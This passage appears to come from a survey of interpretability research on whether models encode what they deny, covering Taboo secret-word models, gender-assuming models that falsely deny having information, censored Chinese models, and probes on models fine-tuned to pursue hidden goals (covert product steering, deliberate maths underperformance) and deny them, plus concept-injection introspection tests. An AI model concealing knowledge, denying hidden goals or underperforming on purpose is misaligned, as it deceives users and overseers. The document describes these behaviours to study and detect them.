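The experiment would need famous people and unknown people of similar age, sex and ethnicity. *NAMESAKES* (2026) would be a useful starting point, since it contains portraits of 1,269 public figures and uses Wikipedia page views to estimate how famous each one is. It also pairs each real name with a similar fictitious one. If a readout scored the two names equally, it would be responding to the spelling rather than the person.

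The researchers would also need new photographs of the same people, because a model may recognise a widely copied portrait without recognising the face. They would need to crop out clothing, captions and backgrounds too. In Woolf's test, Llama and Mistral named actors from earlier versions of the film, so they seem to have recognised the film and guessed the actors from that.

An ordinary probe trained on labelled photographs of Obama would not be enough. It could learn to connect his face to his name from the labels, even if the VLM had never made that connection. It would be better to test a readout on people it had not been trained on. For example, it could compare a face with the model's own activations for written names:

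s(h, n) = cos(Ah, eₙ)

Here h is the activation from the run with the face, eₙ is the activation when the model reads the name n, and A is a matrix fitted to other famous people. For each new face, the readout ranks 200 candidate names, so it would put the right one first 0.5% of the time by chance. Accuracy for unknown people should stay near that level, because the model can't have learned their names. If it were higher, the readout would probably be using clues such as ethnicity. Applying the same method to the vision encoder's output would show how much of the connection between face and name was already there.

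The next step would be to run the same model on the same faces with and without the face-blind rule. Because the system prompt comes before the image, the rule can change the language model's activations even at the image positions. The question would follow the image, as Anthropic's *Vision* recommends. An unrelated instruction of similar length would serve as a control, since any extra text might alter the activations.

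Suppose the right name ranked first for 60% of famous faces without the rule and 5% with it. The rule would then seem to stop the model from forming most of the names in a way this readout could detect. If the figure stayed at 60% while the model claimed not to recognise anyone, the names would still be encoded. The researchers could also replace the face-blind rule with one telling the model to say openly that it doesn't identify people. If the names were equally readable under both rules, the rules would differ in what they led the model to tell the user about its abilities.

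Removing an instruction wouldn't remove a habit the model learned in training. To study that habit, researchers would need versions of the model from before and after the relevant training. With an open model, they could instead train one copy to refuse questions about faces and another to answer them, using the same pictures for both.

Even if a probe can read a name from the activations, that name might not affect the output, so the final test would have to change the activations. Researchers could take the final-position activation from a famous face under the rule and copy it into a run on an unknown face without the rule. If the model then gave the famous person's name, the activation must have contained it in a form that later layers could use. If the model declined to answer, the result would be inconclusive, because the patch might have carried over the refusal as well as the name.

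## A concealed word: models trained to withhold what their activations show

With the face-blind rule, outsiders can only guess what the model recognised. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a secret into a model, so they know what a readout should find. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* with *Taboo models*, named after the board game in which players describe a word without saying it.

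The researchers fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model with 9 billion parameters, each with its own secret word, such as "smile", "moon" or "dance". Another model wrote the training conversations, in which an assistant gives hints and a user guesses wrongly or asks for another hint. The secret word never appears in the conversations or the prompt, so each copy had to infer it from the hints.

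Taboo models are meant to keep their word secret even when a user guesses it correctly. However, no user in the training data guessed correctly, so a model that answers "Not quite" to the right word may have learned to reject every guess. The hints are better evidence of withholding because they depend on the secret word, so the model must have access to the word even though it never writes it. When Cywiński and colleagues gave the hints to a different language model, it identified the word from at least one of ten hints for 95% of the Taboo models.

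### Reading the word at layer 32

In the copy of Gemma 2 9B whose secret was "smile", the logit lens gave that word a high probability at around layers 30 to 37 of the model's 42. The probability often peaked at predictable tokens such as "a" and "the". Cywiński and colleagues chose layer 32 for all the models because the secret word often appeared there.

They asked each model for a hint and applied the lens at every position in its response. They then averaged the probability of each token t over the n positions:

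s(t) = (p₁(t) + … + pₙ(t)) / n

Next, they excluded every token in the model's response, since a Taboo model avoids writing its secret word. They took the tokens with the highest remaining averages as guesses at that word.

Suppose a hint has three positions. The lens gives "face" probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, "smile" 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, and "happy" 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15. The averages are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the hint contains "face", the readout drops it and guesses "smile". An auditor who didn't know the rules of the game would have no reason to drop "face".

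The second readout was a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), the kind of network that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used in one of their steering experiments. In its simplest form, it turns an activation h into a list of features f, then uses them to rebuild the activation as ĥ:

f = ReLU(E·h + b)

ĥ = D·f + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants b and c so that ĥ stays close to h while only a few entries of f are above zero. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of f measures how strongly that direction is present. Researchers hope each direction corresponds to a concept a person can name. Cywiński and colleagues used an existing SAE with about 16,000 features, built for layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B.

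An SAE's features have numbers but no labels, so before the test the researchers matched each secret word by hand with the closest feature, or with two features for "dance". They then ran the SAE on the activations from each hint and selected the features with the highest average value. In a response from the "smile" model, feature 9936, the one matched with "smile", was strongly active at several tokens, although the word never appeared.

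Matching features to words by hand makes this readout look more practical than it is. The test counted "smile" as found if feature 9936 was among the most active. An auditor who didn't already know the possible secrets would have to work out what each active feature stood for.

Output-only methods use only the text a model writes. Examples include asking for the secret, starting the model's reply with "My secret word is", and having another model guess the word from the hints. The table gives success rates as percentages. Each model answered ten prompts, and in the first column a model counts as solved if any of the ten attempts found the word.

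| Method | Found in at least one attempt | Most frequent guess correct | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, top guess | 35.0 | 25.0 | 16.5 |
| Logit lens, top five guesses | 75.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| SAE, top feature | 35.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| SAE, top five features | 55.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 |
| Asking directly | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Starting the model's reply, after three hints | 70.0 | 60.0 | 57.5 |
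| Another model guessing from the hints | 95.0 | 80.0 | 54.5 |

The 75% figure for the logit lens is based on up to 50 guesses per model, five for each of ten responses. When the researchers used only the most frequent guess, the lens was wrong for at least three-quarters of the models. The activations did encode the secret, but the hints revealed it more reliably, which is unsurprising because the models' task is to give good hints.

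### Refusing to tell and denying there is anything to tell

Later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. For the first, they trained new Taboo models with the words "gold", "moon" and "flag". For the second, they trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to follow a *side constraint*, an extra instruction in the prompt, without ever revealing or decoding it. The instruction, such as to answer in the style of a telegram, was written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. For the third, they trained a set of Gemma models to give advice suited to one gender, although the users never stated theirs.

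The study describes all three as denying what they know, but its examples include both refusals and denials. In the Taboo models' training replies, the assistant says it can't reveal its secret word, which is a refusal that admits there is a secret. A gender model trained to treat every user as a woman gave a denial. It said "I have no information about your gender" and added that it couldn't determine it from the conversation. It was true that the conversation contained no clue, and the model would have made the same assumption about anyone. But the claim to have no information was misleading, because the assumption was shaping the model's advice.

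To compare readouts, the researchers gave a smaller language model the prompt, the reply, and any words or feature descriptions that the readout produced, and had it guess the secret. One new readout listed the tokens whose input vectors were closest in direction to the activation. The table gives the results for prompts that pressed a model to reveal its secret. The figures for words and genders are percentages of correct guesses, and random guessing would score 50 for gender. The figures for the side constraint are similarity scores out of 100 for the best of five guesses.

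| What the guesser received | Secret word | Side constraint | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Plus top logit-lens tokens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Plus tokens most similar to the activation | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Plus descriptions of SAE features | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Plus tokens most similar to SAE features | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Plus the best output-only method | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

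The best output-only method did best in every column, although the SAE descriptions came fairly close for gender. For the Taboo models, the activation readouts were far more useful with ordinary prompts. When users asked for hints, the logit lens raised the guesser's success on secret words from 42.1% to 84.0%. The same readout from the original Gemma model lowered it to 19.4%, so the useful signal came from the fine-tuning rather than the prompt. For the other two kinds of secret, the type of prompt mattered much less.

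When users demanded the word from a Taboo model, the guesser identified it only 4.1% of the time using the logit lens. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without using its secret. They read the activations at the tokens that open the assistant's turn, so the word could still have been encoded elsewhere. But the result suggests that a model can store a secret in its weights and refuse to reveal it without encoding it in the activations during the refusal. Showing that a model has learned a secret therefore doesn't establish that the secret was encoded when the model refused to reveal it or denied having it.

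The gender models give better evidence that a model can withhold information while denying that it has it. The readings came from words such as "my" in the user's question, so by themselves they show only that the model had encoded a gender before it replied. But when the researchers started the reply with a phrase such as "The gender I've concluded for you is:", the guesser named the right gender from the completion 95.5% of the time. The information could therefore influence the model's output in nearly the same context that had produced a denial.

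### Censored political topics

A model that hides the word "smile" is useful only for research. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) looked for concealment that developers had trained into models for their own purposes. They studied Chinese developers' open-weight models, which often refuse to discuss sensitive political subjects or make false claims about them. Their 90 test questions covered twelve topics, including the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs.

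When asked how the relatives of the dissident Liu Xiaobo were treated after he won the Nobel Peace Prize, Qwen3-32B wrote in one reply that they had faced no special restrictions and in another that the authorities had often monitored them. This variation suggests that the model had learned the facts, although the researchers deliberately favoured questions that drew both true and false answers.

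A second model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, provides stronger evidence. Over ten attempts per question, it stated 26.5% of the relevant facts more often than it contradicted them. After Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned it on honest answers about unrelated topics, the figure rose to 73.2%. The training examples contained none of the censored facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

Casademunt and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect the false answers, using 306 pairs of statements. In each pair, the model made the same true statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but the user had asked for accurate information in one case and false information in the other. The probe therefore had to learn how the instruction changed the activations. The researchers then applied the probe to the models' answers about politics, where no instruction mentioned lying.

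This probe can only indicate that an answer resembles one the model gives when told to be inaccurate. Unlike the Taboo readouts, it can't recover what the model left out. The table shows the percentage of answers that the probe and simpler methods each classified as false.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: false answers | Qwen3-32B: true answers | Qwen3-VL-8B: false answers | Qwen3-VL-8B: true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
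| Linear probe | 85.7 | 43.0 | 68.7 | 3.2 |
| Same model, judging the answer as another model's | 80.9 | 8.3 | 95.5 | 29.0 |
| Same model, asked about its own answer | 77.6 | 27.0 | 20.5 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini judging the answer | 89.8 | 6.1 | 99.1 | 6.5 |

The probe's balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on true and on false answers, was 71.3% for Qwen3-32B, compared with 86.3% when the model judged the answer as if it were another model's. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the two methods were about equal, at 82.7% and 83.2%. The probe also did poorly on responses to ten political questions that the researchers had set aside for tuning, where its AUC was about 0.55 for both models, close to chance. The probe takes less compute to run, but it revealed little that the model wouldn't state when asked to judge the answer as another model's.

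Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 95.5% of its false answers when they seemed to come from another model, but admitted to only 20.5% of them when asked about its own. This gap does not necessarily show withholding. The model also "confessed" to 51.6% of its truthful answers, so its confessions bore little relation to whether the answers were true. In addition, only the prompt about another model's answers asked whether they were evasive, which might have led Qwen3-VL-8B to reject official-sounding prose without recalling any facts.

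Casademunt and colleagues also used an SAE to look for the censored facts. A feature associated with handing out leaflets was active when they asked the model how Falun Gong practitioners abroad organise protests, which could be a trace of relevant knowledge. But most of the active features were closely tied to words already in the text, and the researchers found no evidence that SAEs recovered the facts effectively.

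### Larger probes and identical denials

Probes trained on more varied data did much better on the same 90 questions. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled about 163,000 conversations, half of them containing a statement the model should recognise as false. They tested four probe designs on six models, and every design reached an AUC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model. Their test was easier, because they kept only answers that a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. True and false answers about politics also tend to differ in tone, and a probe might rely on that difference.

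The next experiment largely removes the difference in tone. It used eight versions of the open model Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. In one comparison, two versions denied the same goal, one falsely and the other truthfully. A probe distinguished them with an AUC of 99.5%, which nobody could do from the text alone.

The results for the eight individual models were more mixed. The probe had to distinguish a model's denials of its own goal from its truthful denials of other goals. The AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five models, but only 63% for one trained to underperform in maths. The median across all eight was 90.8%.

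Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained almost the same median, 91.3%, without a probe. They asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probability of an admission with that of a denial. An admission was relatively more likely after a false denial than after a true one. The information that distinguished false denials from true ones was therefore affecting the model's output probabilities, even though the model had just denied its goal.

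### Secrets stored in training

In most of these experiments, the model learned the secret in training, and the secret was absent from the conversation. A Taboo model therefore conceals knowledge but doesn't deny a perception. The side-constraint model is a partial exception because its secret instruction is in the prompt, but it refuses to decode the instruction and doesn't claim that none is there. Concept injection comes closer to denied perception because it places content directly in the activations of the current run.

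This difference affects what a readout can establish. A photograph of a pedestrian is part of the input whenever the model is asked about it, whereas a trained secret may influence only some conversations. One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' models learned to steer business customers towards renting computing power from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and to deny doing so. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved like the original Qwen.

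The model denied the goal in both settings. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free customers. The weights were the same both times, so you can't tell from the model's training alone whether a denial was false. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, with a free customer, the model might be said to believe it has no such goal. A simpler reading is that nothing in that context activated what it had learned.

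The maths model showed a similar effect. The probe's AUC rose from 63% to 93% when the researchers included an example of the model's hidden behaviour in the conversation. The probe may therefore have failed earlier because the goal was not active, rather than because the probe itself was faulty.

Another objection is that secrets implanted for research may be unusually easy to read. Casademunt and colleagues warn that such training can produce behaviour that is narrow and easy to detect, or unlike the dishonesty of deployed models. For an earlier draft of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge*, the researchers trained the Taboo and gender models only on material related to their secrets, which biased the models' activations towards the secrets and made the activation readouts unrealistically effective for the Taboo models. They later added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data to prevent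 this.

The first Taboo models, from May 2025, were trained only on the guessing game, for up to ten passes through the data, so the success rates reported for them may also be too high. Even the later models learned their secrets in a single round of fine-tuning. Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets learned over several stages of training could be spread more widely through the network and be harder to read.

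The SAE results fit this expectation, since they revealed "smile" in a Taboo model but little about censored politics. However, the two secrets differed in form as well as origin. A single common noun can correspond closely to one feature, while many of the political facts take a sentence to state. The objection is also weaker against probes that detect lies without recovering their content. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did better on most censored models than on several models with implanted goals.

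## An injected concept: the output says no while the middle layers say yes

When a model trained to keep a secret denies having one, it can be hard to establish what it had encoded at the time. *Concept injection* largely avoids this problem. Researchers add a vector that represents a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and then ask whether the model notices anything. They know which concept they added, where and when, so if the model says it detects nothing, they know what it is denying.

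Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced this test at Anthropic. To make a vector for a word, he recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for the same request about other words:

v = h(bread) − mean h(other words)

This is a *steering vector*, like the one Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used to correct answers about colour, but for a single concept. Lindsey told each model that he might inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one. He added the vector from just before the question until the end of the reply.

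Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials when it was injected at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. A trial counted only if the model claimed detection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. The vectors didn't make the models say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".

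Even these models failed to report the concept in most trials. Lindsey's success rate is based on the models' written answers, so it doesn't show whether their activations had registered the injection when the answer was no.

### Injecting a concept into an earlier turn

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues investigated this in *Latent Introspection* (2026), using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open 64-layer model designed for programming. They recorded pairs of activations for prompts such as "Please talk about cats" and "Please talk about anything", followed by various openings to a reply. For each layer, they centred the pairs and used their first principal component, the direction along which they varied most, as the steering vector. Adding the "cat" vector while the model wrote made it talk about cats, so the vector represented roughly what they intended.

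The experiment relies on the model's *key-value cache*. At every position, each attention layer computes a key, which helps determine how much later positions attend to that position, and a value, which contains the information they retrieve from it. The software stores both so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. If researchers add a vector while the model processes one message, the vector's effects stay in the cache after they stop adding it.

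The procedure had four steps:

1. Add the vector in layers 21 to 42 while the model processes a first user message and a fixed reply.
2. Keep the cache but stop adding the vector.
3. Ask "Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message?" and start the model's answer with "The answer is".
4. Read the probability that the next word is "yes", or P("yes").

The text was identical with and without the injection, so the model couldn't infer the answer from anything it had written. The researchers had also stopped adding the vector, so it couldn't act directly on the answer. Any difference in P("yes") had to come through the cache.

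Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested nine concepts: cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music. Their standard prompt complicates the results. Its first message said that only half of the trials would involve an injection, but ended by stating that a concept had been injected into that message and the next. The prompt included this statement even when there was no injection, so a model that always said "yes" might simply have believed the prompt.

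### A denial that depends on the prompt

With this prompt, P("yes") averaged 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so anyone reading only the model's answers would conclude that it had not detected the injection.

The researchers then added a document to the first message, containing an argument that language models can introspect, a description of how earlier activations reach later computations, and the abstract of Lindsey's paper. P("yes") was now 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

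The document also made the first message longer, which gave the model more positions containing the injected concept. To control for this, the researchers replaced it with meaningless Latin filler of the same length. Accuracy was at most 57% with any of the other documents, including the filler, compared with 70% for the document about introspection. Accuracy here means

accuracy = ½ [P("yes" with injection) + P("no" without injection)]

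so the document's score is ½(0.399 + 0.992), or about 70%, and guessing would score 50%.

Accuracy rose to 68% with no document and 84% with the Latin filler when the researchers asked a vaguer question, whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". But this question is easier, because if the injection makes death prominent in the model's activations, the model can correctly answer that a concept is salient without detecting that anyone put it there. Results were similar when the researchers falsely told the model that they had fine-tuned its weights instead of changing its activations, so the model doesn't seem to detect how the concept got there.

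Two larger models responded differently to the document. The table gives their accuracy as a percentage on the question about an injected thought.

| Model | No document | Document about introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55 | 88.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2 | 37.9 |

Llama-3.3-70B detected injections fairly well without the document. With the document, P("yes") rose to 97% when there was no injection. Accuracy was 37.9%, which implies that P("yes") was about 73% with an injection, so the injection made the model less likely to report one. The document can therefore change how likely a model is to say "yes", as well as how well it distinguishes trials with an injection from trials without one.

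### Reading the answer layer by layer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the logit lens to the position after "The answer is". At each layer, they added up the probabilities of several spellings of "yes" and its Chinese equivalent.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the injection began to affect the reading at around layer 48, some way after the last layer where the researchers added the vector. The effect was largest at around layers 58 to 62, where P("yes") approached 100% with an injection. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The researchers say this pattern was consistent across prompts, including those where the model's final answer was almost always "no".

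Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar pattern in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where a model denied detecting an injection it had received, the ratio of P("yes") to P("no") in the middle layers was far higher than in trials without an injection, and it fell again near the output. The size of the increase is unclear, because the main text describes it as often 10 to 1,000 times, while an appendix gives a range from a million to a trillion.

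### Which concept the activations identify

A high P("yes") in the middle layers doesn't show that the activations identify the concept. To test whether they do, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and "no injection", shuffled the order between trials, and asked for the number of the injected concept. They used the logit lens to read the probability of each number, then removed "no injection" and rescaled the other nine probabilities to add up to 1.

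They summarised the results with *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here x is the injected concept, y is the concept the readout chooses, and the sum covers every combination of the two. If the choice is independent of the injection, p(x, y) equals p(x)p(y) and every logarithm is zero, so I is zero. If the choice always identifies the concept, I is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Each bit is equivalent to halving the number of equally likely possibilities.

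On the question about an injected thought, mutual information was 0.61 bits without a document, which is like narrowing nine possibilities to about six. With the document about introspection, it was 1.05 bits, which is like narrowing them to just over four. The highest figure across all 24 combinations of question and document was 1.66 bits, or about three possibilities, with a poetically worded question and a text about the history of introspection in human psychology. In that condition, the readout identified programming 99.9% of the time, death 89% and truth 86%, but never cats or bread.

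The table shows how uneven the layer 62 results were with the document about introspection. The last column gives each concept's average probability across all nine injections.

| Concept | Probability when it was the injected concept (%) | Average probability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7 | 43.0 |
| Truth | 95.6 | 32.1 |
| Love | 38.9 | 4.8 |
| Music | 11.8 | 6.3 |
| Fear | 10.2 | 1.6 |
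| Death | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| Creativity | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Cats | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Bread | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The middle column averages about 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. Programming and truth account for most of this, but the readout also tended to choose them when the researchers had injected something else. A coding model may favour "programming" whenever it is unsure. Even so, "love" was eight times as likely after an injection of love as on average, so the activations contained some information about the concept.

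Information about a concept can persist without the model recognising that someone injected it. Lederman and Mahowald make this objection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept it, and their own results support it, because mutual information was highest in conditions where the model's yes-or-no answers were no better than chance. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification (r = 0.68), but the two larger models showed no significant correlation.

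### A general push towards "yes"

An injection could also raise P("yes") without the model detecting anything, a confound called *yes-bias*. If the vector makes "yes" more likely for any question, the model will appear to detect injections.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama-3.1-8B. They injected concepts into a sentence, asked the model whether it had detected a thought there, and measured how much the injection changed the difference between the logits for "YES" and "NO". With the strongest injection at the first layer, this method classified 97.3% of trials as detections. They then repeated the injections with factual questions whose answer was "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

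The two kinds of question gave almost identical results. With the strongest injection at the first layer, the logit difference rose by 3.19 for the question about injection and 3.22 for the factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the correlation was 0.999. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the apparent detection came entirely from a general shift in the logits. The 97.3% is also a misleading description of the model's answers. The logit difference was −3.96 before the injection, and adding 3.19 leaves it at −0.77, so the model still favoured "NO" on average.

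*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) makes the same comparison, but with the same model, layers and strengths, so it isn't a strong independent confirmation.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran similar controls on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Injections changed P("yes") by less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with a clear answer. This does not rule out a yes-bias, because P("yes") was already close to 0% or 100% for these questions, where even a large change in the logits barely affects the probability.

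With the document, the injection raised P("yes") from 0.8% to 39.9%, which multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 82. If P("yes") for a factual question started at 0.001%, the same change in odds would raise it to only 0.08%, well within the limit of 0.2 points. If it started at 0.01%, it would rise to 0.8%, and the control would detect the bias. The factual questions are therefore useful as a control only if their starting probabilities were not too extreme.

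Questions without a clear answer provide a better test. The researchers asked six, including whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and P("yes") started at about 50%. Multiplying the odds by 82 would raise 50% to 99%, but injections changed these probabilities by at most 8 points, so a uniform push probably doesn't explain the 39.9%. The test would be less convincing if the 50% were an average of questions near 0% and others near 100%, because those questions would have the same problem as the factual ones.

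Four other questions had a definite answer that the model often got wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injections changed P("yes") on these by up to 25.8 points, and with several of the documents the change was larger than on the question about injection. Injection can therefore affect answers the model is unsure of, even if they have nothing to do with its activations. With the document about introspection, the change on the injection question was larger, at 39.1 points. But four questions are too few to show how much of the result this kind of uncertainty could explain.

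The researchers also replaced each concept vector with random noise of the same size. Noise raised P("yes") by an average of 0.24 points across 16 prompts, while concept vectors raised it by 21.1. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction. This doesn't rule out a yes-bias, since concept vectors might push towards "yes" in a way that noise doesn't.

Lederman and Mahowald looked for a narrower bias by keeping the format of the injection prompt but changing the question. They told Qwen3-235B that Donald Trump would inject a thought into a cow's mind in half of the trials, then asked whether he was doing so. When nothing was injected into the model itself, it always said no. With a strong injection at layer 30, it said yes in 16.3% of coherent replies. When told that researchers could make it feel that it had hands, the model claimed to feel this 29% of the time under the same injection.

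These rates were lower than for the question about the model's own injected thoughts, and the researchers conclude that some real detection remains at the layers they focused on. But at many other layers, the model was just as likely to report an injection in a different model, even though it had no evidence about that model's activations. Ordinary factual questions wouldn't have revealed this bias.

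### Locating an injection

A model can't succeed by favouring "yes" if the answer is a number. Hahami and colleagues therefore showed Llama-3.1-8B ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which it was. They moved the injection through all ten positions to balance out any preference for a particular number. The model's accuracy reached 88%, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83% accuracy.

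The model could therefore use information about the injection to answer a different question, even though it showed no sign of detection on the yes-or-no question. This worked only for injections in the early layers. When the researchers injected a concept at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in the next layer increased their attention to the correct sentence more than to any other. They attribute the result to general-purpose mechanisms like this one rather than to a special circuit for introspection.

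The model might also have found the sentence by noticing a word that seemed out of place, as it would in ordinary text. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested this in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. All three could locate an injection among ten words better than chance. When the researchers instead replaced one word with the concept's name, accuracy was low. The models were therefore responding to something about the injection that the written word didn't reproduce.

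### Detecting something without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can detect something unusual without identifying the concept that caused it. In their tests of 821 concepts, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies at the best layer for detection, but it named the concept correctly in no more than 13.9% at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had been reading the concept from its activations, we'd expect more of those guesses to be related to the injected concept.

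They then tried to change identification without changing detection. In one experiment, they replaced the model's earlier reply, "Ok", with the name of the concept, such as "Bread". This raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4, and identification rose more than detection at every layer. In another experiment, they stopped adding the vector when the model began its reply. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less often when the injection had been in the later layers.

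The timing also suggests two separate processes. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones took 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. The model may first detect an anomaly, then name the right concept only if the continuing injection pushes its text toward that concept.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the results of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. The numbers on their list were shuffled, so a tendency to say "death" couldn't by itself produce the right number. The vector was also no longer active when the model chose from the list, so the cache must have preserved something about the concept. But the model could have detected an anomaly by one process and retrieved the concept by another.

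Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested six VLMs with a blank grey image and found that the models differ in how often they can name an injected concept they detect. Qwen3-VL-8B reported detecting 61.3% of injected concepts but named only 3.3% exactly, while Gemma-3-27B reported detecting 44.7% and named 31.3%. Gemma named only 3.3% when it was given the same injection but asked for the first word that came to mind, so steering alone doesn't explain its success. None of the other models that followed the instructions did better than they had on the first-word prompt.

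When they also showed Gemma a picture of an unrelated object during the injection, detection fell from 44.7% to 15.3%, even though the concept, layer and relative strength were the same. What a model reports about an injected concept can therefore depend on what else it is processing. Stronger injections also made Gemma more likely to mistakenly report seeing the injected concept in the image, which it did in 22.7% of trials at the usual strength and 51% at twice that strength.

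Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether detection concerns the model's activations. They added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept, without intervening on its activations. Four open models often classified these as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. They conclude that the models detect something unusual rather than an intervention on their internal states. A program could do the same by printing "my activations were altered" whenever an activation's size passed a threshold.

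Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that an unusual prompt also changes the activations, so a model that mistakes one for an injection may be wrong only about the source of the change. They haven't tested whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B can tell the two apart. If it can't, even the near-100% reading for "yes" in its middle layers may reflect only that something was unusual. The model's final "no" would then conflict with evidence of an anomaly, but not necessarily with knowledge that someone had injected a thought.

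### Suppression or recalibration

The late fall in P("yes") might be *suppression*, in which the last layers act specifically against reports of unusual internal states. Or it might be *recalibration*, in which these layers routinely adjust the scores for every kind of question, and the logit lens reads the scores before the adjustment is complete. In that case, a reading of 100% at layer 60 would be an intermediate value, not an answer that later layers suppressed.

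Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three possible causes but don't test them. Post-training may have discouraged claims about internal states, the pretraining text may have made such claims seem unlikely, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to "no". They cite one experiment that fits the first explanation, in which removing a refusal direction from Gemma-3-27B made it report injections more often.

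The simplest form of recalibration would lower the logit for "yes" by the same amount in every run. This doesn't fit the figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Without a document, the injection raised the final probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. A constant adjustment wouldn't change that ratio, so it would also have been 1.5 at layer 60. If P("yes") was 99% there with an injection, it would have been 98.5% without one, and the lens would have shown almost no difference. The lens showed a large difference, which must therefore have shrunk in the last layers. This calculation is approximate because it uses rounded averages and assumes that the runs without a document reached the same peak as the others.

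The last layers also don't lower every "yes", since the model still answered "yes" to factual questions when that was correct. Lederman and Mahowald also applied the lens to simple factual questions whose answer was "no", and injections mostly left the ratio of "yes" to "no" at or below its normal level. The lens therefore doesn't produce a misleading "yes" after every injection. Repeating this with the question about the cow would be useful, because if "yes" rose and fell in the same way there, the pattern would not be specific to detecting injected thoughts.

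The results for identifying concepts are harder to explain as suppression of a "yes", because mutual information also fell in the last layers when the answers were numbers. The fall remained after the researchers removed the "no injection" option and rescaled the rest, so those layers must have changed the probabilities of the nine concepts relative to one another, not only moved probability from them to "no injection". They may have made the model less certain about all nine, which would be closer to recalibration, or removed information about the injection more generally.

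Neither explanation has been tested directly, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues didn't intervene on the last layers. Researchers could find the attention heads and other components in those layers that make "yes" less likely after an injection, switch them off, and ask the model a wide range of questions. If the model then reported injections accurately and its other answers stayed the same, that would be good evidence of suppression. If it also became overconfident about snakes' eyelids and pizza, the same components would probably be part of how it answers any question it is unsure about.

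## How refusal training affects the denial of injected concepts

*Post-training* turns a model that only predicts text into an assistant. It often teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and many assistants also learn to deny having thoughts or feelings. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggested that this training also suppresses reports of injected concepts, because a model that has learned to deny having thoughts will deny detecting an injected one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite the experiment in that paper as fitting this explanation, and it is the most direct test so far of whether training makes a model issue a false denial.

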